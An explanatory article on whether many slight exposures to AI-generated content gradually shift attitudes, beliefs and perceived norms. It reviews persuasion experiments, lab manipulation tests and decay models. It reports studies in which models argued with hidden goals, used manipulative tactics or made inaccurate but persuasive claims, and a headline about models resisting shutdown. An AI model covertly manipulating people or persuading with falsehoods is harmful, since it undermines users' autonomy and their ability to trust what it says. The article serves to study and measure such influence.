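# Measuring cumulative attitude drift from many small exposures to AI-generated content

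## What is cumulative attitude drift?

Cumulative attitude drift is a gradual change in what people like, believe or consider normal, caused by many exposures to some kind of content, each with only a very small effect. An exposure is one encounter with a piece of content, whether or not the person attends to it. Researchers have looked for this drift in the audiences of newspapers, television and social media. They have recently begun to look for it in people who encounter synthetic content, because these encounters are now frequent and mostly too slight to change someone's mind immediately. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video made entirely or mostly by AI.

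An office worker might encounter AI-generated content several times in an ordinary day and finish it with the same opinions. At breakfast, she searches for news of a rent-control proposal in her city and reads the AI summary above the links. At work, she accepts her email program's suggested ending for a sentence, which is a little warmer than what she had in mind. Over lunch, she scrolls through a feed that includes AI-generated posts and pictures, though she can't tell which ones they are. In the evening, she asks a chatbot how to answer her sister after a quarrel and gets a sensible, kind reply.

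Her day is a common one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 60% read AI summaries at the top of search results, 49% use chatbots and 24% use them daily. One in ten turns to chatbots for emotional support or advice. Some people do not know how much of this material they see. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 45% of adults reported seeing such summaries often or extremely often, and 13% were not sure how often they saw them. The email may also matter a little, since *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) cites earlier work in which AI-suggested replies changed how people saw one another.

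Suppose she is mildly against rent control in January and mildly for it by December. She has drifted if the summaries, posts and chats in between moved her, each by an amount too small for her to notice. If her rent went up by a third in June, that probably explains the change instead.

Repetition might cause this drift in three ways. People may come to like something more because they have seen it before. They may find a statement more believable because they have heard it before. They may also treat what they keep seeing as a sign of what other people do or approve of.

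### Attitudes, beliefs and perceived norms

An attitude is how favourably a person evaluates something, such as a policy, a group or a technology. Eagly and Chaiken's *The Psychology of Attitudes* (1993) describes it as a tendency to evaluate a particular entity with "some degree of favor or disfavor". There are hundreds of definitions, and Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, in the handbook chapter *Attitudes* (2005), regard this one as perhaps the most conventional.

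A belief is what a person takes to be true. Albarracin and colleagues define it as a judgement of how likely a thing is to have some attribute, such as Coca-Cola being sweet. They concede that the boundary between beliefs and attitudes is thin, because a liking for social psychology could be restated as a belief that social psychology is good. In practice, the difference is whether the claim can be checked. Anyone with a thermometer can confirm that water freezes at 0 °C, but most political and aesthetic preferences vary from person to person, and no measurement can show which is correct.

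A perceived norm is what a person thinks others commonly do (a descriptive norm) or approve of (an injunctive norm). It is a kind of belief and can be wrong, but a separate term is useful because a perceived norm can change while the person's own tastes stay the same. Normalization is when something comes to seem more common or more acceptable.

In AI companionship, the use of a chatbot as a friend or partner, people's opinion of a chatbot can become less favourable relative to an alternative while a belief about AI in general grows stronger. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked every weekday with one of several versions of a language model. The researchers had adjusted some versions to seek a relationship, with humour, professed feelings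 and talk about themselves, and others to avoid one. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions believed more strongly that AI really is conscious, by 4.93 points, than those who had used the relationship-avoiding versions.

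Perceived norms can also change independently of a person's other beliefs and attitudes. In interviews for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), people in romantic relationships with chatbots described a kind of romance that is increasingly visible but still stigmatised in most offline settings. Someone who reads about them may raise her estimate of how many people have an AI partner, which is a descriptive norm, while still thinking that most of her neighbours disapprove, that the chatbot feels nothing and that such relationships are a bad idea. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes users who doubt whether their feelings toward an AI are socially acceptable, because no settled conventions exist. Perceptions of what others approve of may be easier to shift where such conventions are missing.

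The wording of a question determines which of these a study measures. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people hold five daily conversations with a chatbot about their relationships. Before and after, participants rated how comfortable they were with the statement that it is acceptable for people to have friendships with AI. The average rating rose by 0.468 points, compared with 0.744 for sharing intimate information with AI and only 0.17 for seeking advice. The paper lists these items under norms, but they measure the respondent's own view, and a person can find AI friendship acceptable while supposing that most people do not. The results show normalization in the sense that participants found these practices more acceptable themselves, but give no evidence either way on whether they came to see them as more common or more widely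 approved.

Slow change is also hard to measure because attitudes may not be stable. Albarracin and colleagues explain that people sometimes retrieve a stored evaluation and sometimes construct one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A post read at lunchtime can therefore change someone's answer to a survey at two o'clock but have no effect by evening. A change counts as drift only if some of it lasts.

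### Drift, persuasion, manipulation and learning

Cumulative attitude drift is a change in a person's attitudes caused by many exposures, each with a nearly negligible effect. Most research on AI and opinion instead concerns one-off persuasion, where a single message or conversation is meant to change a person's mind. The effect of one-off persuasion can last without being drift. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later, but that effect came from a single conversation.

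Alongside the four-week companionship trial, Kirk and colleagues ran a second study with 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. A month of relationship-seeking AI raised people's wish for future AI companionship by 5.83 points relative to relationship-avoiding AI. After a single conversation, the difference was 1.29 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Belief in AI consciousness followed the same pattern, with a difference of 4.93 points after a month and 0.88 after one conversation. These results are what one would expect if the effect builds with repetition, but they don't prove that it does, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, and a difference they could not distinguish from zero may still be real but small.

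Writers define manipulation by its method, but they draw its boundary in different places. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, focus on systems that exploit cognitive biases and emotional vulnerabilities to steer people toward harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation more broadly, as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent.

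Drift easily meets that broader test, since people who drift are seldom aware of it. Taken literally, the test would also classify much ordinary cultural influence as manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the same document's view that much of the influence of AI-generated content is benign or even beneficial. It seems better to ask separately whether the change built up from many small exposures and whether anyone used deceit or exploited a weakness to produce it, since both can be true. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that this was its purpose. The aim was hidden, but the chatbot offered arguments, which users could weigh and reject.

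Drift is harder to distinguish from learning. If the summaries correctly report that the office worker's city built fewer flats last year than the year before, and she comes to believe it, she has learned a fact. But ten summaries that draw on the same source contain no more evidence than one, so if her confidence rises with each of them, the extra confidence is drift. Researchers can compare a belief with the facts, but they have no such check for attitudes. A person who warms to rent control over a year may have been persuaded by good arguments or may only have got used to the phrase, and her rating will look the same in both cases.

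Drift does not include change that would have happened anyway. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a gradual, often unnoticed shift to a state that a system "would not typically reach on its own". But nobody observes the state a person would have reached on her own. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, everyone talked to a chatbot. The study randomised only whether the chatbot personalised its answers, which made no detectable difference to views of AI friendship. Because the study had no group kept off chatbots, the rise in acceptance could come from the conversations, that week's news or answering the same question twice.

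Comparing heavy users with light users does not solve this. In the Pew Research Center survey, 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. Adults under 30 are also more likely than those aged 50 and over to expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years (48% compared with 37%). These figures do not establish that chatbots make young people more negative about AI, because younger and older adults differ in many other ways.

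Attitudes can drift without anyone intending it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that ranking systems and engagement targets can shape what people see without anyone wanting a harmful result. They imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the user may find other interpretations harder to consider. The quarrel with the sister could develop this way. Li and colleagues present their case as an illustration and offer no evidence that it is common.

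The word "drift" does not imply harm either. A person might gradually lose an unfounded fear of vaccines, grow contemptuous of her neighbours, or come to prefer shorter emails. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues do use the word negatively. Their examples include growing acceptance of conspiracy beliefs, and they associate drift with a loss of agency. Li and colleagues are more careful. They note that people ask for advice because they want it to change something, that repetition can strengthen learning, and that anyone who alleges harm has to name the bad outcome and connect it to the use of AI.

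### How researchers express the size of an effect

To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers use a randomised comparison, in which they randomly assign people to an exposed group or an unexposed group. Rent rises, news and ageing then affect both groups about equally, so if the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the exposure caused the difference.

In a hypothetical study, two thousand people use an AI assistant for two months. Its answers slightly favour rent control for a randomly chosen half of them and are neutral for the rest. Everyone then rates rent control from 0 to 100. The neutral group averages 50 and the other group 52, so the effect is 2 points.

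Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 25 and the answers form the usual bell shape, about two thirds of people lie between 25 and 75. Dividing 2 by 25 gives an effect of 0.08 SD, which researchers can compare with the result of another study that used a seven-point scale.

A different two thousand people would have given a slightly different estimate, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. In the example, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.2 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one twice as large as the estimate. With eight thousand people and the same averages, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.9 to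 3.1 points, which excludes zero.

In this literature, "percentage points" can mean points on a scale from 0 to 100, as in the companionship trial. It can also refer to a share of people, so if support for a policy goes from 40% to 43%, it has risen by 3 percentage points. Kalla reports results in both SDs and shares of people. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. The smaller effect is about a tenth of the larger in SDs but about a twentieth in percentage points. Rounding accounts for some of this mismatch. The rest is unsurprising, because the share changes only when people change their answer, and how many do so depends on how many were already close to switching.

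Changes reported in SDs can be hard to compare across studies, because studies may divide by different measures of spread. Akbulut and colleagues divide by the variation that remains after their statistical model accounts for stable differences between people. That remaining variation is smaller than the full spread of answers, so the same change equals more SDs than it would in a study that divides by the full spread.

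An interval around zero can be informative if it is narrow. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of relationship-seeking AI on emotional health at 0.00 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a large average benefit or harm among the participants is very unlikely. But even with about two thousand people talking to an AI almost daily for four weeks, the study could not rule out an effect of 0.034 SD, the size Kalla found for political attitudes.

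## What do current tests of AI persuasion measure?

Researchers usually study one-off persuasion with single-exposure tests, which measure people's attitudes just after one message or conversation. These tests show how far a model can shift an attentive person's attitudes when it is instructed to persuade them. The office worker's ordinary day is quite different, and researchers disagree about how much the large effects in these tests tell us about influence in everyday settings.

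### How a single-exposure test works

Suppose the office worker is paid a small fee to take one of these tests on a survey website. She first rates her agreement with a statement, such as "my city should cap rents", from 0 to 100. Software assigns her at random to one of two groups. In the treatment group, she spends about ten minutes chatting with a model instructed to argue for the cap. In the control group, she chats with a model about something non-political or watches an unrelated video. Afterwards, she rates the same statement again.

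As in any randomised comparison, the effect is the difference between the two groups' averages at the end. The researchers need the first rating mainly for precision. People's first answers predict their second ones well, so an analysis that includes both can set aside most of the difference between people who already liked the policy and people who already hated it. In its simplest form, the calculation is

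final rating = a + b × first rating + c × treatment + error

where treatment is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and c is the effect. Nothing in the equation refers to time or to the number of exposures. Researchers can question people again months later to see how much of c survives, but the exposure still happened only once.

### What the largest tests found

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues drawn from a list of 707. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the leading models of the time moved opinion by around 10 points. Training mattered more than model size. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the researchers believed the two were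 the same size. The difference came from post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a model responds. A developer could therefore make a model noticeably more persuasive without making it larger, perhaps unintentionally.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Messages by two models moved them 6.1 and 6.9 points, about 3 points less than conversations with the same models. These messages are the study's closest equivalent to the AI summaries in the office worker's day, but the two aren't very similar. A search summary seldom sets out to persuade anyone, and she may read only its first line.

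In 2024, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, an experiment described in the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They later ran similar experiments around elections in Canada and Poland. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads. However, the figures for ads came from earlier experiments, and Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that the participants and settings differed.

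Chen and colleagues tested an ad and chatbots side by side in the first of two experiments, which involved 19,145 people in total. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. A conversation with a model raised support by 20 percentage points, and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The doses were unequal because the typical participant received 614 words from the chatbot, several times what a speaker can fit into a minute. In the second experiment, in November 2025, average effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The instructions mattered about as much as the model. GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points when simply asked to persuade and 11.0 when asked to rely on information, so a test that uses a single prompt can easily rank models in the wrong order.

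Ads are a weak comparison for an AI that can reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with skilled human persuaders, in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and, in a separate experiment, raised more money for charity than canvassers did, though participants were donating from a £1 bonus.

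The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. This is mildly reassuring about everyday exposures, which rarely involve 15 minutes of dense argument. It is less reassuring that people had little sense of which claims were false, and that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

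In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed political issues rated them a second time, five to ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About 14% of the models' effect remained, compared with 36% to 42% after a month in the *Science* study. Two measurements from different studies are not enough to estimate a decay curve, but most of the effect had faded in both. Still, the remaining 1.9 points came from a single conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers call for tests of whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

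### Attitudes and actions

A change in people's ratings matters less if their behavior stays the same. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

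The conversations' effects on support for the petition were only weakly correlated with their effects on signing it. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures.

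These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they compare a small number of conditions rather than individual people. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the interval is wider. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to find. The researchers' other analyses give a more convincing reason to keep the two outcomes separate, because attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who did. A study of drift that asks only about attitudes could miss this kind of change, since a person who has agreed with a cause for years may start acting on it without her rating changing.

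### Tests by AI labs

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, treats manipulation as a possible severe risk. In September 2025, the company added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which identifies abilities that could make a model dangerous (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber misuse and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts this coverage among the framework's strengths, which suggests that it was not yet standard among AI companies. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the new manipulation threshold "exploratory".

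The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Many tiny changes could in principle add up to a substantial one, but a lab would have to test for longer than one conversation to find out.

The manipulation test reported in Google's Gemini 3 model card, the document released with the model, measures belief change over one conversation, not cumulative drift over many. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated a belief, chatted with a model for at least five turns, rated the belief again and then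 chose whether to commit to an action and whether to commit money. The model always had a hidden goal. It was instructed to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive in another.

The control group in these studies read information cards that already favoured one side, so the measured effect is what a conversation adds to slanted reading. If the cards and the model lean the same way, any change caused by the slant alone appears in both groups and cancels out. This design is reasonable for testing chatbot manipulation, but for studying drift, the effect of the cards would be at least as interesting.

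Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, but this did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs or behaviour changed. A lab therefore can't rely on inspecting transcripts to learn how a model affects people. The researchers do consider that minor harm to individuals might become large-scale harm to a society. One session can measure small effects across a population if enough people take part, but measuring drift, where small effects add up within one person, takes repeated sessions.

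*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes some older tests by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI had models write arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and paid contractors to rate them. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. The raters judge only how good an argument looks, so the test doesn't measure whether it changes anyone's opinion. When researchers in Zurich covertly posted GPT-4o's arguments on the forum itself, their accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds, so contractors' ratings may underestimate what a model can do. In a 2024 Anthropic benchmark, Claude 3 was roughly as persuasive as people.

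Labs can run longer studies. Google DeepMind, for example, ran a five-day trial of conversations about relationships, though the trial did not test how far a model can shift opinion.

### What a single exposure leaves out

Current tests of AI persuasion omit repeated exposure to the same slant, even when participants return. In the studies with debaters and canvassers, many participants held several conversations, but within each study every new session concerned a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their estimates for the number of earlier conversations, which was right because they wanted the effect of one conversation. A study of drift would need to vary how often people encounter the same slant and compare the results.

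The tests also require participants to read and reply, and the same researchers excluded anyone who failed an automated check of whether they were engaging with the conversation. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the typical participant typed 68 words on an issue that the researchers had assigned. The office worker might scroll past the same argument in two seconds, or she might never raise the subject because she asks her chatbot about recipes and her sister. When users choose the topic, most of their conversations may give a model no occasion to argue for anything, and the rest may concern issues they already have firm views on.

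In most tests of AI persuasion, participants hear one side of an issue and rate the issue within minutes, before they can hear objections from a friend, a newspaper or a rival campaign. Outside the test, AI messages would often replace other attempts to persuade, or compete with them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody can translate an effect per conversation into a net effect on society without knowing how often AI messages do each.

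Low attention, free choice of topic and competing messages are all reasons to expect smaller effects in daily life than in the tests. But the tests could also understate the effects because they leave out perceived norms, or what participants believe other people think. Their main questions are about what participants themselves think or will do. If fifty AI-generated posts in favour of rent control left the office worker's own opinion unchanged but convinced her that most of the city was in favour, a standard persuasion test would record no effect.

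### Strong effects in studies, little sign of them elsewhere

Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli looks for AI persuasion in the November 2026 US midterms and finds hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of that. But polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what one would expect if the ads had persuaded voters. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% of those targeted replied.

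Foreign influence operations provide similar evidence. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and by Tadepalli's account none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that co-ran several of the persuasion experiments, reports little evidence that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. Linch gives these impressions more weight than the experiments and, with moderate uncertainty, places the general persuasive ability of current AI between that of a median person and a median professional.

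The midterm evidence is only suggestive. Polls miss for many reasons, and the failure of an AI-generated ad is little evidence about the effect of conversations. The texting figure is more useful because it shows that large effects in studies are compatible with undetectable effects in elections. Conversations in the immigration experiment raised support by 20 percentage points. If every voter who replied to the campaign's texts had an equally effective conversation, the 1.7% reply rate means that support among all the voters contacted would rise by about a third of a percentage point, which is too little to detect in an election result.

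One reply to the sceptics is that their evidence could not have revealed slow influence. Tadepalli's election argument depends on a late swing that the polls would have partly missed. If AI content had moved opinion gradually over the previous two years, the polls would already have included the change. Tadepalli also deliberately leaves out indirect routes, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that AI will swing elections soon but warns of a "steady erosion" of trust in institutions, which is a claim about drift.

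Influence may also take a form that agreement ratings don't capture. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian influence operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. Researchers at Clemson University followed fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president from social media into Google searches. A person who searches for such a story has spent time on it even if she rejects it.

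The reply shows only that elections are a poor place to look for slow influence, not that such influence exists. Its best support is that search summaries and trusted assistants already have readers, so they largely avoid the problem of attention, whereas a campaign's chatbot has to get a stranger to reply. But Kalla's eight-week experiment tested hidden persuasion under roughly those conditions and found very little change in attitudes. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment covered one economic policy, and the sceptics have no comparable measurement for trust, perceived norms or a period of years.

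## When do small effects add up, and when do they fade?

Small effects add up when enough of each one lasts until the next exposure. If an office worker's morning search summary makes her very slightly more favourable to rent control, but the effect is gone by evening, a year of such summaries will leave her views about where they started. If nearly all of the effect remains the next morning, the next summary adds to it.

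### The carry-over model

The simplest description of this process needs two numbers. One is b, the shift that a day's exposure produces. The other is r, the carry-over, which is the share of yesterday's shift that survives until today. Measured against where her attitude would have been without the exposures,

today's shift = r × yesterday's shift + b

She starts at zero, so her shift is b after one day, b + rb after two and b + rb + r²b after three. After n days it is

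b(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = b(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

Multiplying the sum by r and subtracting the result from the original sum leaves b − brⁿ. Dividing that by 1 − r gives the shorter form on the right.

As long as r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at b/(1 − r). At that ceiling she loses as much each day as she gains, so further exposure only keeps the shift in place. An effect falls by half in ln(0.5)/ln(r) days, which is its half-life, and the total takes the same time to get halfway to its ceiling.

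Suppose each day's exposure moves her by 0.005 SD. If the SD is 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, that is an eighth of a point, far too little for an ordinary single-exposure test to detect. Her total shift, in SDs, then depends on the carry-over:

| Daily carry-over | Half-life | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
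| 95% | about 2 weeks | 0.030 | 0.079 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 99% | about 10 weeks | 0.034 | 0.130 | 0.298 | 0.50 |

At 95% she ends up 2.5 points warmer towards rent control, which she might never notice. At 99% the shift is 12.5 points, more than the leading models achieved in a whole persuasive conversation in the *Science* study.

Carry-over therefore matters as much as the size of each effect. Doubling b doubles the ceiling, and so does halving the daily loss from 5% to 2.5%. Carry-over is also easier to get wrong, because 95% and 99% sound similar and produce totals that differ by only 0.004 SD after a week. Even eight weeks may be too short to distinguish them. If exposure in Kalla's stealth-persuasion experiment was spread evenly over that time, the shift of 0.034 SD implies a small ceiling at either rate, but the ceiling is about 0.036 SD with a carry-over of 95% and more than twice that,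 about 0.079 SD, with 99%.

### Adstock

Advertisers have used the same model for decades to estimate how long a campaign keeps affecting sales, and they call the accumulated effect adstock. Simon Broadbent introduced the formal model in 1979. *Estimating Advertising Half-life and the Data Interval Bias* (Fry, Broadbent and Dixon, 1999) calculates each period's adstock as that period's advertising plus a fixed share of the previous period's adstock.

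Cited half-lives for the short-term effect of advertising on sales range from 7 to 12 weeks, which means a daily carry-over of roughly 98.6% to 99.2%, close to the bottom row of the table. Applying these figures to attitudes would be a mistake, because someone who tries a brand of coffee due to an ad may keep buying it out of habit long after the ad has stopped influencing what she thinks of it.

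In advertising research, the longer the interval between data points, the longer effects appear to last. Fry and colleagues simulated 1,456 days of sales with half-lives they had set, added the sales up into weekly or four-weekly totals, and tried to recover the true half-lives. Their estimates were best when they kept the advertising figures daily, even though the sales figures were coarser. A drift study that surveys people once a month could similarly overestimate carry-over, and therefore the ceiling. Recording exposures daily should help.

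### Complications

The model assumes that every day's exposure adds the same amount, which is unlikely because the tenth post about rent control in one day probably does less than the first. Advertisers usually deal with these diminishing returns separately from adstock, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In Meridian, Google's model for estimating how advertising affects sales, a second curve flattens as advertising increases, and analysts can apply it before or after they calculate adstock. The order matters for drift because a curve applied before adstock limits what one busy day can do but still lets the days accumulate. If analysts apply the curve after adstock, it limits the accumulated total, so a person with a long history of exposure hardly responds to more.

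Wear-out is a decline in b over weeks or months as people tire of a message. If each day's exposure had 2% less effect than the previous day's, the total could not exceed 0.005/0.02, or 0.25 SD, even if nothing ever faded. Something like this may have happened in the companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the relationship-seeking versions lost most of their advantage in engagement within twenty conversations. This is a guess, but AI-generated content might wear out more slowly than an ad, since a model can put the same slant in different words every time.

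Opposing messages also reduce the net daily push. If the office worker's newspaper shifts her attitude the other way by an amount c each day, the ceiling on her drift becomes (b − c)/(1 − r). When c equals b, she doesn't drift, however high the carry-over r is. Campaign ads mostly cancel out in this way because both sides buy them where the race is close. A faint slant in a popular AI assistant may meet less opposition, since people seldom argue against something they haven't noticed.

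Many people have also been exposed before a study begins. *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* calls this pretreatment and shows in two studies that it can change an experiment's results. In the simple model, pretreatment does not distort a randomised comparison, because both groups have the same history and extra exposure adds the same amount regardless of that history. With diminishing returns, however, a study of people who already use chatbots heavily might find no effect of further use because most of the effect has already happened.

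One way around this is to stop exposing a random half of the users and see whether their attitudes drift back. Four weeks without exposure would remove about three quarters of the accumulated shift if the daily carry-over were 95%, but only about a quarter if it were 99%.

Finally, people differ in how easily they are influenced and how long the influence lasts. Suppose one person in ten has a daily carry-over of 99% and everyone else has 90%, with the same b of 0.005 SD. The average ceiling is then 0.095 SD, about the same as if everyone had a carry-over of 95%. But the ceiling is 0.50 SD for the first group and 0.05 SD for the rest, and a study that reports only the average would not show this difference.

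### How quickly do effects fade?

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) provides the best-known estimates for political ads. It matched about 12,000 telephone interviews from the 2000 US presidential campaign with records of which ads had run in each respondent's area and on which days. Seeing an ad on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect on voting preference as seeing one in the previous six weeks.

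The effect's half-life was about four days, though this estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. It was 11 days with a constant carry-over share, as in the model above, and as little as two with curves that fall steeply and then flatten, which fitted the data slightly better. Between 5% and 10% of the effect was left after 42 days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was one or two days and the researchers found no lasting effect, although few of those races had enough early advertising to reveal one.

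The study was not a randomised experiment, and campaigns choose where to advertise. The ads had no detectable effect on the 7% of respondents who said they watched no television news, which is a reassuring check.

Hill and colleagues also calculated how ad effects would accumulate over a campaign. If one presidential candidate's ads reached each household twice a day for six weeks and the rival's reached it once a day, the first candidate would gain about 2.9 percentage points by election day. Roughly half of this gain would come from ads in the last week and half from the remaining effect of ads in the previous five weeks. In the lower races, the gain would be similar, but nearly all of it would come from recent ads. When carry-over is this low, a steady flow of messages can sustain an effect, but the effect disappears soon after the messages stop.

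The effects of newspaper opinion articles seem to last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five libertarian articles or nothing. The average immediate effect was 0.52 SD among 3,571 members of the public and 0.28 SD among 2,181 journalists, policy staff and other professionals, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. About half of the effect remained after ten days. When the researchers questioned the public sample again after thirty days, the effect had barely changed since day ten, whereas halving every ten days would have left only an eighth of the original effect.

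Coppock and colleagues suggest that reading an article briefly brings certain considerations to the front of the reader's mind and also gives her information that she keeps. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* points out that the early drop may also occur because people initially give the answers they think the researchers want. If so, part of the immediate effect was never a change of attitude, and the true b is smaller than it looks while the true carry-over is higher.

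A fast part and a slow part can coexist in the carry-over model, and the slow part turns out to matter most. Suppose 90% of each day's 0.005 SD has a daily carry-over of 80%, while the other 10% has a carry-over of 99%. The effect of one exposure then has a half-life of about four days, and about 7% of it is left after six weeks, which roughly matches the figures for presidential ads. (The numbers are chosen to match. Other combinations would fit too.) The ceiling is

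0.0045/0.20 + 0.0005/0.01 = 0.0225 + 0.05 = 0.0725 SD

More than two thirds of this comes from the slow-fading tenth of the effect. An analyst who knew only the four-day half-life and assumed a constant carry-over would have predicted a ceiling of about 0.03 SD. Six weeks of data can't show whether the slow part fades at all. If what remained after six weeks were permanent, daily exposure would keep adding about 0.12 SD a year with no ceiling.

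The small effect left at the end of a long follow-up matters most for drift and is also the hardest to measure. The longest study to follow up the same people several times after AI conversations is a University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025). In it, 632 Americans spent around four minutes either talking to GPT-3.5, which argued for legal markets in kidneys, or writing a paragraph about their own view. The groups differed by 0.42 SD immediately afterwards, 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen.

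This looks like the same pattern of a quick drop and a long tail, but the last two differences were not statistically significant. By week eighteen only 350 participants were left, about 85 of them in the control group, so the 95% interval for the difference between groups runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4 SD. That is consistent with no effect and with one almost as large as at the start. Sheen concludes that the change persisted, on the grounds that people who had talked to the AI still differed from their first ratings, by 0.16 SD, while the control group's change was not significant. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the groups, because one group's change can be significant and the other's not without the two changes differing reliably from each other, particularly when the first group is three times as large.

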